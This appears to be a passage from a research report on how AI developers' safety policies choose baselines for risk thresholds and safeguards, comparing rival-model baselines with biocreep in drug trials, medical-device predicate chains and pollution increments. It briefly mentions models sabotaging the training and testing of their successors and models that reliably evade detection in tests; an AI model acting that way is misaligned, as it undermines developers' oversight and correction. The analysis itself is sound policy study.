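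Some of this risk arises before a model's public release. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of AI sabotage to be greatest inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training and testing of their successors. A rival's product doesn't reduce this risk, because the company creates it by using its own model.

### What a company must establish about its rival

To justify lowering its safeguards because of a rival's model, a company has to establish how capable that model is, how well protected it is, and how lowering the company's own safeguards would change total risk. Williams and colleagues found that companies' frameworks didn't explain how they would establish any of this.

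Capability is hard to judge even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's closed model, a company may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do.

Open-weight rivals are easier to test because anyone can download them, and OpenAI tested several before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that a version of gpt-oss they had retrained for misuse did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's High threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, this version might have slightly increased biological capabilities. OpenAI therefore accepted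 a possible small increase and did not show that there was none.

Safeguards are harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders can't always infer the rest from a model's behaviour. Different methods can also give equally good protection. According to Williams and colleagues, developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't measure anyone else's. The comparison is simpler for an open-weight rival, since users can remove its safeguards. For closed models, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies could share enough information, publicly or privately, to make comparisons possible.

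The effect on total risk depends on whether attackers would switch models, whether the models complement each other, and how many users and systems there are. The company also has to decide how large an increase in risk is worth worrying about and which safeguards it can relax without exceeding that amount.

Mistakes can build up across these three judgements. A company with an independent 80% chance of getting each one right would get all three right only about half the time. The errors may also be biased. A company under competitive pressure has reason to overestimate its rival's capability and underestimate its rival's safeguards, and both mistakes would help it justify lowering its own safeguards.

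It therefore matters what a company does when it can't tell. OpenAI says it will lower its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, so the safeguards stay in place if OpenAI lacks the information to do so. Some of Anthropic's strictest promises apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, such as evidence that none will soon match its most capable model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions are met. The promises then don't apply, although the company says it may still choose to delay or pause.

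### When the change is small and the risk is enormous

If a company gets all of this right, the total risk can still be intolerable even when the company adds little to it. In the example of three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first such AI is 90% likely to be unsafe, so the total risk is 99.2% × 90%, or 89.28%. The third developer changes the outcome only if the other two fail, which has a 4% chance. It must then succeed (80%) and build something unsafe (90%), so it adds 4% × 80% × 90%, or 2.88 percentage points.

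| Developers | Total risk if each has an 80% chance | Added by the last developer | Total risk if each has a 1% chance | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 0.90% | 0.90 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.79% | 0.89 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 2.67% | 0.88 points |

The example was a reply to a critic of marginal risk, who had assumed that with three to ten leading developers, each would account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. The critic argued that a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is still unacceptable. In the example, the third developer's share is only about a thirty-first. The critic accepted the correction but replied that the original estimate works better when risks are small. The right-hand columns support this, since the third developer adds almost exactly a third of the total when each developer's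 chance of success is 1%.

The commenter who devised the example thought it described a terrible situation, and noted that the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination. The risk falls by 2.88 points if one of the three developers stops, by 17.28 points if two stop, and to zero if all three stop. If each developer considers only the 2.88 points it can remove by stopping alone, all three will probably carry on.

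How much that matters depends on whether the developers could agree to stop. The critic argued that with risks this large they would face something like a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. A developer working alone would have little reason to accept a 72% chance of extinction. Karnofsky doesn't see the real race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, one developer can remove only about 2.88 points of risk by stopping.

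Another commenter objected that people join AI companies because they think they can improve the odds, not because their added risk is small. If the third developer's system in the example had a 50% chance of being safe instead of 10%, and each developer that succeeded was equally likely to be first, the total risk would fall from 86.4% with two developers to about 76% with three. This reason for taking part depends on being safer than the others, so a company can't rely on it while lowering its safeguards to match theirs. The critic replied that the objection was to the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, not to anyone's motives for working on AI.

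The critic also compared AI developers with two careless laboratories, each with a 1% chance a month of starting a pandemic. The second laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to the first. A marginal calculation wouldn't excuse it either, because its own accidents raise the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%. The comparison fits loss of control better than misuse, where the same attacker might use either of two models.

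A case where the added harm really is zero is a better test of the moral question. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If one mine had protected the worker, the other four would still have caused the disease, so no single mine's failure made a difference. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway.

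Anthropic now answers the two questions separately. It promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk even if the company adds little to the total. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, prefer this to retaining a promise to pause with an exception for small increases in risk, because the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that an increase was small even when it wasn't. But they doubt that a company reporting unacceptable risk while carrying on would provoke the reaction a pause would.

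## What happened in other fields that compared each product with the last?

AI companies have compared new models with their rivals' for only a few years, which is too short to show how far total risk drifts when the baseline keeps moving. Makers of drugs and medical devices have compared new products with older ones for decades. Drug regulators seem to have mostly kept effectiveness from declining, but American device regulators allowed an artificial hip onto the market that needed replacing more than four times as often as the average one.

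### Testing new drugs against old ones

The clearest way to find out whether a drug works is to compare it with a placebo. If a dangerous disease already has an effective treatment, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so researchers give them the existing drug instead. They often run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new drug is not less effective than the old one by more than a small amount, called the margin. A small loss of effectiveness can be worthwhile if the new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

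The new drug can then become the comparator for the next one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this danger "biocreep" in *New Drug Approval* (2010). Successive generations of drugs could become less effective until regulators approve one that is no better than a placebo.

Suppose a placebo cures 50% of patients, drug A cures 60%, and each later drug passes if its cure rate is no more than 3 points below the previous drug's. Drugs B, C, D and E cure 57%, 54%, 51% and 48%. Each passes, but E is 2 points worse than the placebo.

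This worst case is possible but very unlikely in well-run trials. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two drugs, and the new drug passes only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Under the usual standard, a drug that is truly 3 points worse passes 2.5% of the time, so four such drugs in a row would all pass about once in 2.5 million attempts.

Drugs with smaller losses are more likely to pass. If a trial is large enough to give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, a drug that is 1 point worse passes about 58% of the time. Ten such drugs in succession would erase drug A's advantage over the placebo, though the chance of all ten passing is only about 0.4%. Creep can go that far only if nearly every new drug is worse than the last and still passes its trial.

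### How often biocreep happens

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of eleven trials. The first trial compared an effective drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with one that had already passed. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's estimated benefit over placebo. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and counted the runs in which an ineffective drug passed.

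When each drug worked equally well in every trial, this happened in 0% to 6% of runs, depending on the settings. The comparator was the approved drug with the best estimated effect. In the setting examined most closely, the comparator's true effect tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily, because some new drugs were better than the old ones.

Creep became more common when a drug's effect changed between trials. For example, patients who respond well to a class of drugs may stop volunteering once they have found one that suits them. The comparator then works less well than in earlier trials, so matching it is weaker evidence that a new drug works. When the share of responsive patients fell steadily from 95% to 45%, up to 16.3% of runs approved an ineffective drug and up to 4.9% approved a harmful one. Larger trials helped, but up to 10.2% of runs still approved an ineffective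 drug.

The simulation closest to a rolling baseline assumed that new drugs resembled the current standard but were slightly worse on average. When the share of responsive patients also fell, 23% of runs in one setting approved an ineffective drug, compared with none when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed. Ignoring uncertainty about the comparator's own benefit gave worse results, with 48% of runs approving an ineffective drug in the worst setting.

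The rule that a drug must keep half of its comparator's benefit is a relative limit. A relative limit lets a rising risk grow exponentially, but here it applies to a benefit that is shrinking towards zero. If the estimates are right, a 10-point benefit could shrink to 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, without ever reaching zero. Whether the rule works therefore depends on the first trial, the only one with a placebo group. Runs that ended with an ineffective drug had usually begun with an exceptionally large overestimate of the first drug's benefit.

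Reviews of real trials have found less creep than critics feared. GAO examined 175 new drug applications submitted between 2002 and 2009. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 18 of these drugs on the basis of non-inferiority trials, most often with a margin of 10%. GAO found "no evidence of biocreep" among them.

FDA officials gave GAO a likely reason. When the FDA approves a drug through non-inferiority trials, companies usually keep using the old comparator and replace it only if the new drug proves superior. The baseline can therefore move, but normally only to a better drug. The FDA's 2010 draft guidance also recommended choosing the most effective drug available as the comparator. GAO's finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests on a review of trial designs. As GAO points out, nobody can measure how much benefit over placebo has been lost when no trial in the chain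 includes a placebo group.

In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) pooled the results of 63 registered trials. The new treatments did slightly better than the old ones on average, so Beryl and Vach concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average".

Patients have done well mainly because the new treatments were good. Non-inferiority margins alone would not have guaranteed this. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate what would happen if 69% of new treatments were truly worse than their comparators. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse, and only about two fifths of the trials had margins strict enough to keep that chance below half. The 69% is an assumption,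 and a treatment can be worse than its comparator while remaining far better than a placebo.

Conditions are less favourable for some products. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found wide margins in trials of coronary stents and heart valves that offered no clear advantage to offset a loss of efficacy. It warns of biocreep if companies test each generation only against the previous one. When patients don't stick to their assigned treatments, the two groups look more alike, which adds to the problem. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

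Researchers have proposed two remedies that use a common reference. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins on the original placebo trials as well as the latest comparison. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* deals with studies that look for the shortest effective course of treatment. If researchers shorten the course a little in each new trial, they can end up with one that doesn't work. Testing all the durations in the same trial avoids this.

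### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

American device makers have more freedom to choose their comparators. Under section 510(k) of the main American law on drugs and devices, a company can sell a new device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress began requiring review. Congress intended the riskiest devices to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data, but a temporary exception let some of them use the 510(k) route. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use it.

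*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. Predicates are the earlier devices to which a new one is compared for clearance. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its chain of predicates went back more than five decades and included 95 devices.

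Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing the hip unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the hips were replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that year. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study their products after sale.

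RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a summary by a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes two weaknesses besides the small changes that accumulated over 95 devices. DePuy used a "split predicate", matching three features of the hip to earlier devices although no earlier device had combined all three. The chain also ended at three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash, which surgeons had long since stopped using because patients needed repeat operations so often.

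The original baseline was therefore poor. Comparing the ASR XL directly with the McKee-Farrar would have avoided drift, but it might still have let through a hip much worse than the ones surgeons were using in 2008. A fixed baseline limits how much worse a product can be than the starting point, so if the starting point was poor, a product can pass while being far worse than what is now available.

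Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the da Vinci Si surgical robot back to 50 different devices in 15 product categories, including devices that the FDA classed with surgical sponges and operating tables. They use "predicate creep" to mean change into something new through a series of small steps. To find it, they look for points in the chain where the FDA's product category changes. A new category shows that the technology has changed, but not that it has become more dangerous. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 back to a network of 477 meshes connected by 771 predicate links.

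In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reviewed the 510(k) process at the FDA's request. It concluded that the process could not establish that a device was safe and effective as long as the test was equivalence to an earlier device, though it did not say that the devices already on the market were unsafe. It advised the FDA to replace the process rather than repair it, but the FDA kept it.

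In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, and manufacturers stopped selling them in the United States. Redberg had said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval was not enough, because it doesn't always involve a randomized trial.

Most other devices that need review still go through the 510(k) route. A device that its maker voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court ruled against it. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled predicate. In 2023 the FDA published draft guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with known safety problems, but such guidance isn't legally binding.

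### When people forget the starting point

In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among fisheries scientists, in which the baseline moves without anyone deciding to move it. Each generation, Pauly argued, treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts, the stocks have shrunk again, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. Scientists can then underestimate the total loss and set recovery targets too low.

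Pauly's evidence was mostly anecdotal, and later researchers tested the idea. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the youngest had. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

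Older people may exaggerate the past, so differences between their accounts and young people's aren't enough to show that people's baselines have shifted. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues argued that researchers also need independent evidence that the environment changed. They distinguished young people who never knew the earlier conditions from older people who had forgotten them. When they compared 50 Yorkshire villagers' impressions of local birds with survey data, they found signs of both.

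Pauly's proposed remedy was to use old records, including informal ones such as a fisherman's complaints in the 1920s about tuna getting caught in mackerel nets. Similarly, a company that replaces its comparison model at each release can still calculate the total change if it has kept the original baseline's results and can still run the same tests.

### Two designs that limit creep

GAMAB, the European transport rule, is short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". Engineers compare the overall safety of a new system with that of existing ones, so a new metro line could have slightly more accidents at its doors if it prevented enough collisions to make up for them.

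GAMAB's baseline rolls forward, but the rule allows no increase in risk, and each improvement can raise the standard for the next system. The same rule would have made the ASR XL hip harder to justify, because it would have been compared with the hips surgeons were using in 2008.

The principle has limits. If engineers measure risk per passenger-kilometre, deaths can double when traffic doubles, even if every new line meets the standard. GAMAB also needs a comparable system whose safety record is good enough to copy. Unlike some AI companies' policies, it doesn't let anyone cite a less careful rival to justify lower standards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people.

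The US Clean Air Act instead uses a fixed baseline and limits the total increase in pollution. Since 1977 it has protected areas where the air is already cleaner than national standards require. The baseline is the level of pollution when the first large new plant in an area applies for a permit. The law sets an "increment", the most that pollution may rise above that level, however many plants open later. For sulphur dioxide, the increment for the annual average is 20 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and 2 in large national parks.

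Suppose one new plant adds 12 micrograms and a second adds 6, so only 2 of the 20 allowed remain. A third plant that would add 5 can't get a permit unless existing plants cut their pollution by at least 3. Under a rolling test with a limit of 20 per plant, all three would pass. The third plant has to account for its predecessors' pollution as well as its own. Pollution must also stay below the national standards, even if some of the increment is left.

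The Environmental Protection Agency once adopted a rule that excused plants from a full analysis of total pollution if they added less than a set amount of fine particles. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2013, after the agency conceded that the rule left permit officials no discretion when a small addition would still push pollution over the limit. The agency later advised officials that they could use similar cut-offs case by case. The choice of baseline date also matters, because pollution from before that date doesn't count towards the increment.

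### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bad hip implant harms only the patients who receive it. Total harm therefore depends on how many people get each product, so a good average result, like the one Beryl and Vach found, is reassuring. But someone planning a biological attack can choose among all the available AI models or combine several, so one dangerous model can raise the risk for everyone even if the average model is safe.

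AI capabilities also tend to move in one direction. Drug companies try to make drugs more effective, so biocreep happens when they fall short, and a better drug can reverse it. AI companies try to make models more capable, and dangerous capability grows when they succeed, because some of the knowledge that makes a model useful to a biologist also makes it useful to an attacker. A rolling baseline would therefore probably let through more creep in AI than it has in drugs, unless safeguards improve as quickly as capabilities do.

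The available evidence also differs. Surgeons replace hips every day, so a registry could detect the ASR XL's problems within months. There is no such record for a disaster that has never happened, and waiting for it to happen would defeat the purpose of the test.

Older fields offer closer comparisons for other AI harms. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is like a faulty implant, since it harms the people who use the product. The risk of losing control of AI systems is more like air pollution, because each developer can add to a total risk that everyone shares.

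Williams and colleagues found one field, biosecurity, where people occasionally reason about misuse and accidents much as AI companies do. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the risk from one more laboratory fairly low, while they would scrutinize a new pathogen more closely. Those laboratories, however, work under strict government oversight.

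## Which baselines do AI developers' safety policies use?

AI companies set their own baselines in their safety policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly leave the newest AI models out of the baseline when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. They then consider rivals when deciding which safeguards the model needs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon include recent tools in the baseline, so a rival's release can keep their models from crossing a threshold.

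| Developer | Baseline for crossing | Baseline for safeguards | Date of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry; its researchers in 2024 for AI research; none for cybersecurity | Rivals' models and their safeguards | Version 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023 for novel biological and chemical weapons | A fixed minimum, plus promises that depend on rivals | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
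| Google | A world without generative AI | Rivals' practices and widely available models | Crossing: version 3.0, in force December 2025; safeguards: mid-2025 |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | None given separately | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | None given separately | Mid-2025 |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | None given separately | Mid-2025 |

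The last four companies may have changed their wording since 2025. These policies change often, and Anthropic has issued five versions since February 2026.

Much of the 2025 wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members. The Forum found that members choose a baseline mainly when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release or train further. The survey's entry for OpenAI covers only the clause about rivals' safeguards and omits the 2021 baseline that OpenAI applies first.

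### Baselines that name a year

OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry compares a novice who has the new model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Assuming unlimited access makes the threshold slightly harder to cross, because a real novice might not find or be able to afford every tool. The early date makes it easier to cross, because help that older chatbots already give is counted as part of the new model's effect.

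OpenAI uses a later baseline year, 2024, for AI research. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". It reaches Critical, the next level up, if it does research better than any human scientist, or if it speeds up progress for several months in a row so that an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

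The fixed year matters because researchers start using each new model as soon as they have it, so with a rolling baseline no single release might ever seem equivalent to an extra engineer. The 2024 baseline includes some AI use, since OpenAI's staff had the company's own models that year. It is also hard to apply to people hired later, who have no 2024 baseline at OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

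Anthropic's 2023 baseline appears in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise."

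To apply this, an evaluator imagines a team with millions of dollars, recent PhDs from top programmes and an AI model from 2023, and asks whether the team would still need the specialist. The evaluator then imagines the team with the new model and asks again. Without the footnote, the team in the first step might already have a rival's 2026 model that could do the specialist's work. The new model would then not replace the specialist, and once one company's model had crossed the threshold, no equally capable model could cross it.

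The footnote begins with "E.g.", so Anthropic hasn't strictly committed itself to a 2023 baseline. The footnote also applies only to novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds but doesn't give a year, so evaluators have to decide what to compare the help with. According to the Forum, an earlier version of the policy used 2023 more generally. For its automated AI research threshold, Anthropic uses the pace of progress before AI contributed much to it as the baseline.

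Google's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns the harm a model adds to a "baseline without generative AI", as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). This baseline isn't tied to a year, and it isn't strictly fixed, because better laboratory equipment or online courses could change it. New chatbots can't. It therefore avoids the Forum's objection that a date such as 2023 ignores changes unrelated to AI.

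### Thresholds with no baseline

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has six thresholds, two in each of its three areas, and only three of them refer to a specific year. The other three describe what a model can do. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

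OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet this threshold. In November, OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating. The threshold involves no comparison with earlier models, so Astra's existing abilities did not affect the rating.

Even a threshold like this can change over time. OpenAI's wording refers to "hardened" targets, and defenders who use AI to find and fix their own flaws will probably make such targets harder to attack. A model that crosses the threshold in 2026 might not cross it in 2028 with the same abilities.

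OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity is more ambiguous, because it applies to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. On a literal reading, once one model had removed those bottlenecks, no later model could cross the threshold. OpenAI doesn't seem to read it this way. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

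OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements. It repeats the 2021 baseline for biology word for word but not the 2024 baseline for AI research. Its section on losing control of AI compares models with human experts. The second of the section's three tiers covers models whose impact is broadly equal to an expert's on long, complex tasks and that can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests.

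OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published the second policy. Three months later it announced changes to the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company will adapt the framework to future models and the settings in which they operate, but doesn't mention either baseline year. Axios described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still includes separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities.

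Some smaller developers also leave out the baseline comparison. METR quotes a threshold from the coding company Magic, which treats a model as dangerous if a non-expert could use it to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Magic and xAI also rely heavily on benchmark scores. A model's score doesn't depend on what rivals have released, but the developer still has to show that the score corresponds to real danger. Of the twelve policies METR reviewed, those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds.

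### "Net new" with and without rivals' models

OpenAI and Meta both ask whether a harm is "net new", but they use different baselines. OpenAI uses the question to decide which dangers its framework should track. A harm counts as net new if people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, "without access to frontier AI". OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. But Meta, according to the Frontier Model Forum, asks whether people could already have caused the harm with existing tools, including other frontier models. If another company's frontier model can already help someone make a certain weapon, that harm can be net new under OpenAI's test but not under Meta's.

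Meta also bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified. A model can't do that if a rival's model already makes the scenario possible. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the Critical level and Meta can't reduce the risk. It defines its lower levels, High and Moderate, by how much a model helps someone towards a scenario, so its model could still reach those levels if Meta measured the help against tools older than the rival's model.

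Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for a material improvement over "publicly available research or existing tools". Neither company specifies a year, so both baselines move forward. Microsoft's baseline clearly includes AI models, since it mentions open-weight ones. Amazon's "existing tools" could mean only search engines and laboratory software, or could also include every chatbot on the market.

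### What a follower can never cross

Suppose that in January a company releases a closed model with weak safeguards, and the model gives a kind of dangerous help that no earlier tool gave. In September another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. A third company, the follower, finishes its own equally capable model in either March or October. If all the policies covered this kind of help, and the help were large enough to cross every threshold when nothing comparable existed, the results would be:

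| Wording | Follower finishes in March | Follower finishes in October |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | Crosses | Crosses |
| Best AI models of 2023 (Anthropic) | Crosses | Crosses |
| No generative AI (Google) | Crosses | Crosses |
| Available tools, including open-weight models (Microsoft) | Unclear | Doesn't cross |
| Public research or existing tools (Amazon) | Unclear | Doesn't cross |
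| "Uniquely enable" (Meta's Critical level) | Doesn't cross | Doesn't cross |

The two unclear results depend on whether Microsoft and Amazon count a rival's closed product as an available tool. If they don't, a model that only matches the best closed model can still cross the threshold, as long as open-weight models lag behind. After September, the open-weight model counts as an available tool under either reading, and because nobody can withdraw it, no later model that only equals it can ever cross the threshold.

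Meta's wording has the strongest effect. Only the first model to make a scenario possible can reach Critical, so a company that is catching up never has to consider stopping for that reason. If the first model comes from a developer with no such policy, no company has to consider it. Read strictly, the wording would exempt even the first company's next model, since its earlier model would by then be an existing tool.

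This assumes that attackers can get the help they want from the first model. If the first company's safeguards worked well, a follower's unprotected model would be the first to provide that help in practice, and it could enable harm that no other model would. A moving baseline should therefore include only what attackers can use. OpenAI partly allows for this when it judges safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group looks for rivals' models that have crossed the company's thresholds and for public evidence of how well those rivals protect them.

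Developers also have to decide which models to test against their thresholds, and even OpenAI makes this decision by comparing a model with recent ones. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, but tests smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Several modest updates could therefore add up to a large increase without a test. Testing the next frontier model would reveal the total increase, because OpenAI would compare that model with a 2021 baseline.

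Anthropic has a safeguard against this kind of drift. It promises to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. This baseline stays fixed until Anthropic publishes another analysis, so small gains add up across releases until a model is far enough ahead to require one.

### What changes after a model crosses

Rivals affect OpenAI's choice of safeguards through the Safety Advisory Group's review and through a clause that lets the company relax its requirements in response to a careless rival. OpenAI must announce any such change and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

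This order makes it easier for outsiders to see when OpenAI relaxes safeguards because of a rival. OpenAI must first decide that its own model is dangerous, and it must announce the change. A company that considers rivals when deciding whether its model is dangerous can reach a similar result without announcing anything, because its model never crosses the threshold.

Google's clause is looser. The Forum quotes Google as saying that adoption of its protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Google may also change a model's security level if the model is not meaningfully different from widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The absence of past harm is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. If a model doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%, there would still be a 98% chance of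 no attack in the following year. Uplift studies would provide more useful evidence, but the clause doesn't specify what would count as a demonstration.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let it reconsider its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. The baseline could therefore move before the rival released anything. Anthropic promised to stay more careful than that rival and to push for regulation.

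The promises in Anthropic's current policy that refer to competitors mostly require stronger safeguards. If all its competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and will delay development until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay development. It also promises to keep its protections against known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever others do.

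The Forum suggests that developers could promise safeguards as strict as those currently used across the industry. This is weaker than OpenAI's condition, which allows a company to move towards a careless rival's safeguards but not to match them. The Forum also doesn't specify whether "the industry" means the average company, the most careful one or the least careful one, and the strictness of the promised safeguards would depend on which it meant.

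### How an outside rating treats dependence on rivals

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The ratings cover written promises, which companies may not follow, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

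The researchers found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could lead to a "collective weakening of standards over time". They discuss this practice, along with vague phrases such as "may consider", as a way companies keep discretion over their decisions. Outsiders can't predict what a company will do if its promise depends on products that don't yet exist.

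The researchers also want each company to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, partly so that outsiders can see if it later accepts more. They found that companies had weakened some commitments between versions of their policies without a clear explanation, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a weaker commitment.

A moving baseline is even harder to monitor. Meta could keep the words "uniquely enable" in its policy for years while each new release by a rival expanded what Meta's models could do without reaching Critical. A change log would not record this, because the policy's text would be the same.

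## What do experiments show when the comparison group changes?

Some developers gather evidence for these thresholds through uplift trials. The organisers randomly divide volunteers into groups, set everyone the same task and give the new model to only some of the groups. The rest are the control group, and their tools are the trial's baseline. If they have only the internet, the trial measures the total uplift from AI, but if they have last year's model, it measures only what the new model adds to the old one.

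Suppose that 25% of volunteers can complete a task with the internet alone, 45% with the best open-weight model, 55% with the developer's previous model and 60% with its new one. These invented figures give three different results for the same new model:

| What the control group has | Control group's success | Uplift of the new model | Difference in points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
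| The internet only | 25% | 2.4 times | 35 | 28 |
| The best open-weight model | 45% | 1.33 times | 15 | 170 |
| The developer's previous model | 55% | 1.09 times | 5 | 1,530 |

The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 30 people in each group would probably detect the gain over the internet but almost certainly miss the gain over the previous model.

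A limit designed for one control group may also be useless with another. If a control group already succeeds 55% of the time, no model can show an uplift above 1.82 times, because success rates can't exceed 100%. If a company's limit were 2.8 times, no model could exceed it against that group.

### Trials against the internet alone

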